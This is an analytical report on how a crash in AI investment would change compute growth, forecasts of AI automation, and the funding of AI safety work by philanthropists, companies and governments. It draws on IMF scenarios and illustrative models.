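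| Assumption changed | Years to full automation, no ceiling | Years, with a ceiling after four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Half the compute lost for good in the first year | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| Compute grows 6-fold or 4-fold a year before any ceiling | 10.0 or 12.0 | 19.6 or 21.3 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold or 1.7-fold a year | 9.8 or 11.7 | 16.4 or 24.9 |
| AI raises algorithmic progress to 4-fold a year after year four | 9.2 | 13.5 |
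| Full automation needs 10^33 or 10^41 FLOP | 7.3 or 15.3 | 12.0 or 31.2 |
| Ceiling ten times higher | – | 18.0 |

The difficulty of the remaining gains has the largest effect in both columns. Whether spending reaches a ceiling at all has the next largest effect, moving the date by almost ten years. The height of the ceiling matters much less, since a tenfold difference moves the date by 2.4 years. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that include detailed analysis of the maximum share of GDP but little analysis of whether growth might stop much sooner.

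Algorithms and AI-automated research affect forecasts far more once growth in compute slows, because they then supply most of the growth that remains. The range for algorithms is based on estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. Moving from one end of that range to the other shifts the forecast by about two years without a ceiling on compute and by more than eight with one. Automated research brings the forecast forward by less than two years without the ceiling and by about seven with it.

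The right-hand column may understate the effect of a ceiling, because it is based on the assumption that algorithms keep improving at the same speed after compute slows. If capabilities slow in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues argue, the delay would be longer. Compute growth and algorithmic progress are therefore correlated, and a simulation that drew them independently would produce too many futures in which algorithms improve quickly with hardly any new chips.

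The size of each effect also depends on how wide a range is tested. The compute range of four- to sixfold is Epoch AI's estimate of past growth, and future growth could easily fall outside it. The range for difficulty is much wider because it is based on comparisons with the brain instead of measurements. Better evidence on difficulty might narrow that range and move compute growth to the top of the ranking.

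For near milestones, a sudden loss of compute matters more than the growth rate. If a goal needs only ten times today's effective compute, losing half the compute delays it by almost four months, while the difference between fourfold and sixfold compute growth changes the date by about two months. A company planning for 2027 should therefore watch financing and deliveries closely, even though the same shock would barely change a forecast for 2036.

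### When a short shock still matters

A short-term shock can change a long-run forecast if it slows later growth, for example because chipmakers cancel factories, investors demand faster returns, or lenders finance a smaller share of each project. A 10% fall in spending that ends an expansion of chip supply could do more lasting damage than a 30% fall that buyers make up a year later.

Timing can also magnify a shock when AI's help with research, or investors' enthusiasm, depends on reaching a certain level of capability. Suppose a laboratory's effective compute grows tenfold a year and is due to reach the level at which AI can automate much of its research just before spending hits a ceiling. Once spending hits that ceiling, effective compute would grow only 2.6-fold a year without automation. If a shock halves the laboratory's effective compute shortly before it reaches the automation level,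 it has to make up the loss at the slower rate, which takes almost nine months instead of less than four.

Every later milestone is then late by the same nine months, and the gap in compute widens. If automation raises growth from 2.6-fold to 5.2-fold a year, the laboratory ends up with 30% of the effective compute it would otherwise have had, down from 50% just after the shock. In Davidson's model, a shock could delay the wake-up and the extra investment that follows it in the same way.

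How much this matters depends on how abrupt the threshold is. In the GATE and Davidson models, AI takes over tasks gradually, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI was already speeding up research there by the autumn of 2026. If AI's contribution keeps rising smoothly, a laboratory that falls a few months behind loses some of the help it would have had, but missing any one date does not change its path.

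## How shocks reach spending on AI safety

Companies, philanthropists and governments pay for AI safety work, and a fall in AI investment affects each of them differently. An AI company under pressure can move people and chips from safety research to products within weeks. A donor whose shares have halved in value can usually honour existing grants but will probably make fewer new ones. Government budgets depend on elections and yearly spending decisions, so they change more slowly.

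### Who pays for safety work

Philanthropy is the best-documented source of AI safety spending. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, and its figures total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
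| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

The 2026 total is probably too high. It counts some money twice because funders give to one another. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Without the OpenAI Foundation, and with Longview at its 2025 level, the total would be about $1.46 billion, still more than two and a half times the 2025 figure. Some rows also include grants to other causes. For example, AI received 86% of SFF's 2025 grants, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The figures date from 1 November, before the worst of the autumn sell-off.

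Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher because it combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks.

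AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. An outside estimate from 2023 put the combined safety spending of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. It was calculated by multiplying the size of their safety teams by typical salaries, then doubling the result to cover other costs. Spending must be far higher now, but the figure depends on whose work counts as safety. Anthropic has 5,300 employees. If, for illustration, a tenth of them worked on safety at $1 million each in annual pay and compute, Anthropic alone would spend $530 million a year, almost as much as all 13 funders gave in 2025.

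Companies also support outside researchers. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers five years of compute, which it values at $250 million. An industry fund set up in 2023 with just over $10 million has announced no new grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

Figures for government spending on AI safety are incomplete, so any total for 2025 or 2026 would be a guess. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropists also contribute to the institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million, so a crash could shrink the fund even if the government's contribution held. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI.

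### How quickly each budget can fall

Safety research inside companies can shrink fastest. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team ten months later, after both of the team's leaders had left, while AI investment was booming. Companies are more likely to cut research that may pay off only in several years than work they need in order to sell their models, such as testing them before release and blocking misuse.

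Philanthropists can also change course quickly. Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It is spending faster mainly because it thinks very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and expects new donors to enter the field. A crash could weaken both reasons and reduce the money available at the same time.

Legislators usually set budgets once a year, but an election can change their priorities. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 after promising stricter regulation of AI, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). New rules could make companies spend more on safety even while their total investment falls.

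### How far donors depend on AI shares

About 70% of the money expected for AI safety in 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and SFF. The main donors behind all three have stakes in AI companies or have given such stakes to nonprofits. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, because its wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI.

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit from it personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They have not named the nonprofit. Even after the transfer, the amount available for grants may rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

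SFF has become a less independent source of funding. Its founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In SFF's main 2026 round, Tallinn provided $34.1 million, about as much as the fund distributed in 2025, and Moskovitz provided the other $29 million. Nearly all of SFF's growth therefore came from Moskovitz, who was already the field's dominant donor.

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the November IPO price. The shares fell below that price within a week (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*). By early December they were 45% above it, which would make the pledge worth about $162 billion. Over those few weeks, the pledge's value changed by many times the amount philanthropists give to AI safety in a year.

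Hardly any of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. The founders have begun to sell, with filings that cover $1.96 billion of shares, according to Tangermann. They can sell up to 29% of their holdings once the company has reported its first-quarter results. A crash before then would reduce the value of later gifts. The donors may also prefer other causes, such as global health or animal welfare. If the founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety (both figures are illustrative), the field would receive $560 million a year.

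Moskovitz and Tuna have not published how much of their wealth is in AI shares, so we can show that the largest donors are exposed to a crash, but we cannot calculate by how much.

### The safety-funding ratio

To forecast safety spending S from the safety-funding ratio q (safety spending divided by capabilities spending), a forecaster projects capabilities spending C, assumes a value for q and multiplies:

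S = q × C

For example, the nine companies that TrendForce tracks spent about $465 billion on capex in 2025 and should spend $957 billion in 2026. Manifund's totals imply about $1 of safety philanthropy for every $820 of capex in 2025 and every $520 in 2026. TrendForce expects capex of at least $1.5 trillion in 2027, but the resulting forecast for safety philanthropy depends heavily on which year's ratio is used. At the 2026 ratio, it would grow by more than half to $2.9 billion, while at the 2025 ratio it would be $1.8 billion, slightly less than in 2026.

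Estimating safety spending as a fixed ratio of capabilities spending assumes that both always change by the same percentage (an elasticity of 1). This could be roughly right for a company that reserves a set share of its research budget for safety. There is little reason to expect it of philanthropists, who don't base their giving on Amazon's capital spending.

Estimates of the ratio in circulation run from about 1:100 to 1:10,000. Differences in definition can produce the whole range.

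| Safety spending counted | Capabilities spending counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety team, about 2023 ($1.6–15 million) | DeepMind's total costs (about $1 billion) | 1:67 to 1:625 |
| 13 philanthropic funders, 2026 ($1.85 billion) | Capex of nine companies ($957 billion) | 1:520 |
| AI grants in Coefficient Giving's public database, 2026 to date ($241 million) | Capex of nine companies ($957 billion) | 1:4,000 |
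| Only research on controlling advanced AI (illustrative $100 million) | Capex of nine companies ($957 billion) | 1:9,600 |

Capex is a poor measure of capabilities spending because much of it pays for chips used to serve customers. A laboratory's research budget would be a better measure, but few publish one.

The Center for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) counted only organisations working explicitly to reduce the risk that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. It left out mainstream computer science on topics such as verification and transparency. By this narrow definition, the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two institutes, and $6.6 million in 2016. To reach $1.85 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow by about 75% a year for a decade. Some of that growth comes from the wider definitions used now.

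Higher salaries can also raise the ratio without adding any work. Several researchers moved from nonprofits to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016, and each company researcher was counted as $300,000 of spending a year. According to the count, the moves had raised spending significantly but might have had a smaller effect on output.

The figures also differ in timing, because the 2017 count recorded money when researchers used it, while funders today usually report commitments. The 2017 count spread one set of grants awarded in 2015 over later years, with an assumed 37% spent in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest afterwards. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI covers three years, or about $23 million a year. Manifund cites a report that the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grants across all its programmes by late September but paid out less than $200 million. Safety organisations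 will therefore spend much less than $1.85 billion of this money during 2026.

### What a fall in AI shares does to the ratio

Suppose a donor holds 40% of its wealth in AI shares, those shares fall 60%, and the donor gives away a fixed percentage of its wealth every year. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) If w is the share of wealth in AI and f the fall in price, giving falls by

w × f = 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%

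The effect on the safety-funding ratio also depends on c, the fall in capabilities spending:

change in ratio = (1 − w × f) / (1 − c) − 1

If donors pay for 24% less safety work, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending drops by 16% when capabilities spending falls 10%, but rises by 27% when capabilities spending falls 40%. A higher ratio after a crash therefore doesn't show that safety work was unaffected, and anyone using the ratio should also report the amount spent on safety.

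A forecaster who assumed a constant ratio would predict that safety spending falls by 10% in the first case and 40% in the second, neither of which is close to 24%.

Company budgets keep the ratio closer to its old value. If companies pay for half of all safety work and cut it by the same percentage as capabilities spending, the ratio drops by only 8% in the first case and rises by only 13% in the second. The donor's other assets would probably fall too. If they lost 20% of their value, giving would fall by 36% instead of 24%.

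### The collapse of FTX

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wiped out the wealth of a major AI safety donor. FTX's founders had started the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and by August it had given AI safety projects an estimated $32 million. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million that year, SFF $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, about $5 million. Within months, the Future Fund had become the second-largest of these four funders, with 27% of their combined giving.

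FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Many recipients also had to return payments made after 11 August, because the bankruptcy process covered the three months before the filing. The $32 million may therefore overstate what researchers kept.

Total funding for AI safety recovered fairly quickly. SFF gave about $13 million in its first round of 2023, almost twice its total for 2022. In 2024 Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million, more than all four funders combined had given in 2022. By then the loss of FTX funding was hard to see in the totals, although it had been severe for the projects that depended on it.

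The recovery was possible because the other large donors had made their money elsewhere, mostly from Facebook and Skype. A crash in AI shares would probably take a smaller part of each donor's wealth than FTX's founders lost, but it would hit most of the large donors at once. KSL quotes a charity director who thinks effective altruists, whose movement is behind much of this giving, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That is only partly true in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving's share of the money in Manifund's table is expected to fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, but the field would still depend far more on that one foundation than it did on FTX.

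### Would a crash help or hurt the case for safety?

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that people working on AI safety should prepare for a crash in AI shares. He estimated from option prices that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. If that chance stayed the same and the years were independent, the chance of at least one such loss in five years would be 56%. Todd thought a sell-off might happen if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year. Nvidia's shares fell by almost half in the autumn of 2026, close to the loss he had considered.

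Todd expected donors to lose money on AI shares and their other investments at the same time, perhaps half of their capital. He expected funding to tighten, though probably less than in 2023. He also expected people who had warned about powerful AI to lose credibility, because they would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and new laws would be harder to pass for some years. Layoffs and hostile press coverage could then damage morale, which would make the other problems worse. He did not think this reaction would be rational. A 50% fall in AI shares might push back his forecast of transformative AI by a couple of years, but it would hardly change his view of how much society should spend on safety.

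Some campaigners see a crash as a chance to regulate AI. It could unite artists, privacy advocates, parents and environmentalists, who already have complaints about AI, when the companies have less money and prestige to resist regulation. Critics reply that only investors would be outraged, people would keep using AI, and a giant such as Microsoft would buy any lab that failed. A crash could also make AI more dangerous, because cheap chips might help the remaining researchers find better methods.

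The events of 2026 support neither side fully. Voters turned against data centres before the worst of the sell-off, and the prospect of regulation was one reason investors sold, so politics was affecting share prices. Both arguments are about the reverse, the effect of a crash on politics. Still, the election shows that support for regulation can grow while AI shares are falling. The cause of a crash probably matters most. If AI stopped improving, warnings about its dangers would look exaggerated, as Todd feared. If interest rates or local opposition stopped the building of data centres while AI kept improving, there would be little reason to take those warnings less seriously.

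### How much to spend, and when

The amount donors can afford after a crash may be very different from the amount worth spending. The economist Chad Jones estimated the second amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He estimated that someone who cares only about their own consumption should give up between 1% and 15% of their income to reduce the risk that AI kills them. A simple version of the calculation gives a minimum of 1.8% of GDP, and the average over many simulations is about 8%.

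The result is so high because people value their own survival highly. In US policy discussions, preventing one death is often valued at about $10 million. At that value, reducing everyone's risk of death by one in 100,000 is worth $100 per person, or $34 billion for 340 million Americans. By the same calculation, the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table would be worth spending if it reduced each American's risk of dying because of AI by about one in 1.8 million.

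A later extension of Jones's model adds a modest concern for other people, inferred from what countries spend on saving lives abroad. This raises the minimum from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%. Even 1.8% would be over $500 billion a year for the United States, hundreds of times what philanthropists give to AI safety.

Share prices hardly matter in this kind of calculation. If a recession reduced national income by 5%, the amount worth spending would fall by roughly 5%, while the donor in the earlier example would cut giving by 24%. Most of that cut would happen because the donor had less money, since the need for safety work would be almost unchanged. The model's weak point is its assumption about how much extra spending reduces the risk. If a field has run out of people who can do useful work, another billion dollars may achieve very little.

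Other researchers have asked when a funder with a fixed stock of money should spend it. A model from 2022 imagines a single funder who can buy research or influence over AI developers. Both build up over time with diminishing returns, and influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Money left over earns interest. The funder chooses a spending plan that maximises

∫ f(t) × p(M(t)) dt

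where f(t) is the probability density of human-level AI arriving at time t, M(t) is how much research and influence the funder has built up by then, and p is the probability that things go well at that level of preparation.

Under the model's best plan, the funder would usually spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year during the 2020s. The model's developers put actual spending at no more than 3%. If making AI safe was hard, the best rate was about 35% when AI was likely to arrive around 2030 and about 6.5% when it was likely to arrive around 2050.

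These percentages are not reliable. A reviewer found that the value of last-minute spending depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or millions of dollars. The reviewer considered the model's mistakes serious enough to invalidate the numbers. One of the developers replied that the main results assumed no last-minute spending and so avoided this error. The model also treats all funders as one, although a foundation that spends more may lead others to spend less.

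A funder that spends early has less capital left to lose in a crash. Ignoring investment returns, a funder that spends 3% of its remaining capital each year still has 91% of its original capital after three years, and a crash that took 24% of that would cost it 22% of the original. A funder that spends 35% a year would have 27% left, and the same crash would cost it less than 7% of its original capital.

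A crash can also justify some of the cuts that follow it. If it makes powerful AI likely to arrive later, the best spending rate under the model is slower, so a donor might reasonably reduce giving by more than its loss of wealth. This holds only if the crash delays AI. Laboratories can protect their research for a year or two by moving chips away from customers, so a donor who cuts grants as soon as share prices fall might be cutting them while AI is improving as fast as before.

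### Reserves, long grants and diversification

A donor can soften the effect of a crash by basing each year's giving on its average wealth over the past three years. In the earlier example, if share prices stayed down, giving would fall by 8% in the first year, 16% in the second and 24% in the third. If they recovered after one year, giving would be 8% below normal for three years instead of 24% below for one. The total loss is the same, but smaller cuts make it easier for an organisation to avoid dismissing anyone.

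Three-year grants paid in equal instalments help protect researchers from a short-term shock, because two thirds of each year's payments come from grants the donor made in earlier years. They do so only if the donor can still pay. When FTX collapsed in 2022, some of its grantees did not receive money they had been promised.

Recipients can keep their own reserves. An organisation that has saved one year's budget can maintain its spending for about four years if it loses 24% of its income, but for only a year if it loses its sole funder. Reserves therefore last much longer if one of several funders withdraws than if a sole funder does, provided that the funders' money comes from different sources. The safety laboratory FAR.AI secured over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*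 (2026). Since then Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, has also become a large donor to SFF.

Some funders are more independent. Astralis has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts no money from large AI companies or their employees. In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

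Selling AI shares would reduce this risk. If the donor in the example held 10% of its wealth in AI instead of 40%, the same crash would reduce giving by 6%. The case against selling is that AI shares should do best when AI advances fastest, which is when safety work is most urgent. Holding them for this reason is called mission hedging. Todd estimated that AI companies could outperform the stock market about tenfold if AI transformed the economy, so a donor without AI shares would have far less to spend then.

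Critics answer that donors who profit from AI companies have a reason not to support policies that would hurt those companies. Todd shared this worry but was not convinced that it outweighed the benefit of the money. Coefficient Giving partly addresses the problem for its own investments in AI companies. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its AI policy grants independent of the companies' success, which leaves the charity with the risk of a crash.

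Mission hedging also works badly when AI share prices don't track AI progress. In the autumn of 2026, AI shares fell largely because of borrowing costs and politics, while measured capabilities kept improving quickly. A donor who had held the shares as a hedge would have lost money even though the danger had not decreased.

### Why money can't quickly replace researchers

A safety organisation that has dismissed experienced researchers can't replace them as soon as its income recovers. Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It says that staff time is the main limit on its own growth, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In 2017, the Center for Effective Altruism similarly expected slow hiring to limit spending at new university centres, and it warned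 that several research grants would end together in 2018.

To estimate the delay roughly, suppose the number of safety researchers can grow by at most 25% a year and was growing at that rate before the crash. If the number falls by 24% in a year when it would have grown by 25%, it ends the year 39% below its baseline. It can't catch up, because the baseline already grows at the maximum rate. The delay formula for a level loss gives a setback of about 2.2 years, even if funding returns to normal the following year. A 39% loss of compute would cause a delay of about six months if the stock grows 2.6-fold a year.

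The 25% is illustrative, and some organisations grow much faster. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, went from 6 to 20 employees in six months, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. It is easier to find people to teach or collect data than to lead a research programme, so the limit is probably tightest for senior researchers. Even senior researchers may be easier to hire in a crash if AI companies are also cutting jobs. A donor with cash in reserve could then recruit people who would have been too expensive a year earlier.

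## How scenario forecasts are built and checked

Donors and AI companies have to plan without knowing whether a shock will come or how long it will last. Forecasters can help by describing one possible shock in detail and calculating what would follow. The IMF has published scenarios of an AI crash that run to 2028, while several forecasts of AI in 2030 focus on continued growth. None of these shows how a crash in 2027 would affect compute in 2036.

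### Building a scenario

A forecaster starts from a baseline and chooses a shock, its size and its duration. Before running the model, the forecaster also chooses assumptions about how investment recovers and how funders respond, for example whether companies spend their reserves when lenders withdraw.

Take the illustrative industry from the stock equation, which starts with 100 units of computing power, grows 1.7-fold a year and retires 20% of its chips each year. Suppose buyers borrow a quarter of the money for new chips and lenders stop lending for two years. Reserves replace half of the missing money in the first year and run out before the second. Purchases are then 12.5% below baseline in the first year and 25% below in the second. (All these figures are illustrative.)

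| Scenario | Gap in compute stock after year 1 | After year 2 | After year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves help in year 1, purchases return to their old path in year 3 | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| No reserves, purchases return to their old path in year 3 | 13% | 19% | 4% |
| Reserves help in year 1, purchases stay 25% below their old path | 7% | 16% | 23% |

Reserves halve the gap in the first year but make almost no difference by the fourth. The recovery assumption matters little at first and much more by the fourth year. If a forecaster assumes a full recovery without modeling it, that assumption determines the long-run result, however carefully they modeled the credit shock.

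Funders can also make a shock worse. A chipmaker that finances its customers has less to invest once its own sales fall, so a forecaster might assume that purchases drop further in the second year. Governments and central banks also respond to shocks, and the IMF advises them to prepare a baseline and a few severe but plausible alternatives, with their likely response to each.

### Stress tests and forecasts

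A stress test shows what would follow if a shock happened. A forecast also needs the probability that it will happen.

In October 2025, the IMF used one model to forecast the probabilities of different outcomes and another to build scenarios. For the forecast, it drew past shocks at random and tilted the results towards bad outcomes to match its separate assessment of financial risks. It put the chance that the world economy would grow less than 2% in 2026 at about 25%, and the chance of a US recession that year at about 30%. It gave no probabilities for the scenarios.

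A planner who treats a stress test as a forecast will overstate the danger. If a shock would reduce output by 0.4% and has a 10% chance of happening (an illustrative figure), the expected loss is 0.04%. But a company that wants to know whether it would survive the shock needs to test against the full 0.4% loss, and probably a harsher case as well.

### The IMF's AI correction

The IMF built its October 2025 scenario by adding one problem at a time: higher US tariffs, higher expected inflation, higher interest rates on government debt, tighter credit for companies, and weaker foreign demand for American assets. The tighter credit included a modest fall in US share prices, partly because investors marked down AI companies. The extra interest that companies pay compared with governments also rose, by half a percentage point in rich countries and China and by one point in other emerging economies.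 The IMF assumed that these conditions would last two years.

The IMF later said that the AI correction and tighter credit together would reduce world growth by 0.4 percentage points. This figure includes the effect of higher borrowing costs for companies outside AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of an AI crash alone. The original scenario gave only a combined result for tighter credit and higher government interest rates, which lowered world investment by 3% and GDP by 0.6% in 2026. Higher government rates presumably account for the 0.2-point difference between that GDP result and the later figure. With tariffs and all other factors included, world GDP was 1.2% below baseline.

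The IMF warned that a real correction could do more damage, especially if technology companies cut their investment sharply. It judged American shares to be overvalued by about half as much as in the dot-com boom. But those shares are now worth 226% of annual output, compared with 132% in 2001. If prices fell by half the percentage they fell in the dot-com crash, shareholders would lose about 86% as much wealth relative to the size of the economy.

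### The harsher scenario of October 2026

The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) again tests its baseline against several scenarios. In one, AI investment collapses because productivity or profits disappoint. Asset prices fall steeply, and by 2028 world GDP is 1.1% lower and American output 1.8% lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). An IMF official said that even this scenario would probably not cause a global recession.

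凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts the loss at up to 1.3 percentage points of world growth in 2028. The two figures are consistent only if output was about 0.2% above baseline in 2027, so they may describe different versions of the scenario. Comparing either with the 0.4 points of a year earlier does not show that the IMF has simply become more pessimistic, because the new scenario runs for longer and includes a fall in AI investment, which the old one did not impose directly.

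The crash is one of three paths for AI that the IMF described. In the most favourable one, productivity gains bring strong growth with little inflation. In another, AI works as hoped but chipmakers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the gains arrive. The IMF did not say which path was most likely.

Trade would spread the damage from a crash. World trade in AI goods grew 29% between 2023 and 2025, while total trade grew 8.3%, so Asian exporters would lose their fastest-growing market. Investors outside the United States would also lose money. According to the IMF, AI companies now account for a large share of both stock and credit markets (Irish Times, *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, 2026).

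The IMF's baseline is milder than many AI forecasts. It already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Suppose, for illustration, that AI investment grows 20% in the IMF's baseline and a crash puts it 30% below that path. Investment is then 16% lower than today. For a forecaster whose baseline has investment growing 70%, the same outcome is a 51% shortfall. Anyone who uses the IMF's scenario therefore has to use its baseline too, or recalculate the size of the shock.

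### Why 2028 is too early to stop

Even a perfect forecast of world GDP would be a poor guide to AI investment or the number of chips. The four largest spenders plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026, about 0.6% of world GDP. If they halved that, world GDP would fall by about 0.3% before any knock-on effects. GDP could fall by the same amount without any cut in AI investment if households saved more after a drop in share prices.

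The scenario also ends in 2028, before most of the spending happens. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, 凤凰网 reports. The scenario covers the first three of those years.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a crash leaves the compute stock 30% below a baseline of 1.7-fold annual growth at the end of 2028. Three paths that look the same at that date diverge by 2036. If purchases return to their old path, as in the stock equation example, hardly any gap remains by 2036. If the stock grows at its old rate but never catches up, it stays 30% below baseline and reaches each baseline level about eight months late. If growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, the stock is 74% below baseline in 2036 and reaches the baseline's 2036 level more than three years late.

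The IMF can't choose between them because its 2025 scenario takes the end of the credit squeeze as given. The lasting loss in that part of the scenario, about 1.5% of GDP, must come mainly from permanently higher interest rates. For AI compute, the equivalent question is whether chipmakers cancel factories during the two bad years, and a model of the whole economy doesn't include that level of detail.

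### Forecasts that reach 2030

In its 2025 report on what AI might look like in 2030, Epoch AI extended current trends and examined whether a shortage of money, chips, electricity or data would stop them. It concluded that the trends could continue, with investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This analysis tests whether the baseline is feasible, which is useful because measuring a shock against an impossible baseline would be meaningless. It does not estimate what would happen if investors cut funding in 2027.

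In 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many AI models would exceed the compute thresholds that regulators use. Their forecast includes different scenarios for investment, so it can represent a funding shock more directly. They estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

A cumulative count of models above a compute threshold reacts slowly to a shock, because models that have already passed the threshold stay in the count and a crash can only reduce the number of new ones. If every future training run used half as much compute and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, models would pass the threshold about five months later than in the baseline. Kumar and Manning also counted models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. After an adjustment period, that count would be the same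 as in the baseline, because the largest run would also have shrunk by half. A regulator who tracked the number of "frontier" models this way could therefore miss a severe fall in compute.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review written for governments, says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at about its current pace, or speed up dramatically. That is a good reason to plan for more than one future, but a company deciding how much electricity to buy for 2030 also needs some idea of how likely each future is.

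### Combining scenarios

Suppose a forecaster assigns the following illustrative probabilities to three scenarios for the world's compute stock in 2030. The last column converts each gap into time, using the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year.

| Compute in 2030 | Probability | Position relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twice baseline | 20% | 9 months early |
| Baseline | 55% | on time |
| 0.3 times baseline | 25% | 15 months late |

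The mean is

0.20 × 2 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 1.025

or about 1.03 times baseline. The geometric mean, which multiplies the values instead of adding them, is

2^0.20 × 1^0.55 × 0.3^0.25 = 0.85

The averages differ because the arithmetic mean depends on absolute changes, while the geometric mean depends on ratios. Doubling compute adds 1.0 times the baseline, which outweighs the 0.7 lost when compute falls to 0.3 times the baseline. But that fall divides compute by more than three, so it is the larger change as a ratio. The arithmetic mean is the right average for a quantity such as total electricity use, and the geometric mean is better for dates. Because compute grows by multiplication, a geometric mean of 0.85 corresponds to the average delay across the three scenarios, about two months.

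The mean (1.03 times baseline) and the geometric mean (0.85) both obscure the one-in-four chance that compute crashes to 0.3 times baseline. If that happens, a utility that built for the mean will have more than three times the capacity it needs. The mean is also insensitive to the severity of the crash. If compute fell to 0.1 times baseline, the mean would drop only to 0.98, while the geometric mean would drop to 0.65. Forecasters should publish the scenarios and their probabilities so that readers can choose the average that suits their decision.

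The table probably understates the crash's effect. If growth had slowed to 1.3-fold a year by 2030, the delay would be 4.6 years instead of 15 months.

The probabilities are guesses, and the result depends on them. If the forecaster moved ten percentage points of probability from the baseline scenario to the crash scenario, the geometric mean would fall from 0.85 to 0.75. I would trust such a calculation more for showing which inputs matter than for its result.

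### What a crash tells us about the technology

Forecasters usually ask when AI will reach a given level if investment collapses, but the answer depends on why it collapses. If lenders withdraw because interest rates have risen, laboratories have less money but the technology is as promising as before. If customers stop paying because the products are disappointing, laboratories have less money and forecasters also learn that the technology is weaker than they thought.

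Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that AI will reach some milestone in 2030 and a 30% chance that the problem is harder and will take until 2038. The average date is 2032.4. Suppose also that a crash delays the milestone by one year in either case. After a crash caused only by expensive credit, the probabilities stay the same and the average moves to 2033.4.

Now suppose that products disappoint, and that this is four times as likely if the problem is hard. The odds of the hard case rise from 3:7 to 12:7, which is a probability of 63%. The average date, including the lost year, becomes about 2036. The forecast has moved by about 3.7 years, but the loss of money caused only one of them. The rest is bad news about the technology, which would have been just as true without the crash. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

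A government considering a tax on data centres should expect a smaller slowdown in AI than an investor who has watched several new models fail, because the tax would take money away from AI companies without making the technical problems harder. It is a mistake to apply estimates of how much AI slowed after past crashes to a shock with a different cause. In the first AI winter, for example, progress was slow partly because money was short and partly because the problems were hard.

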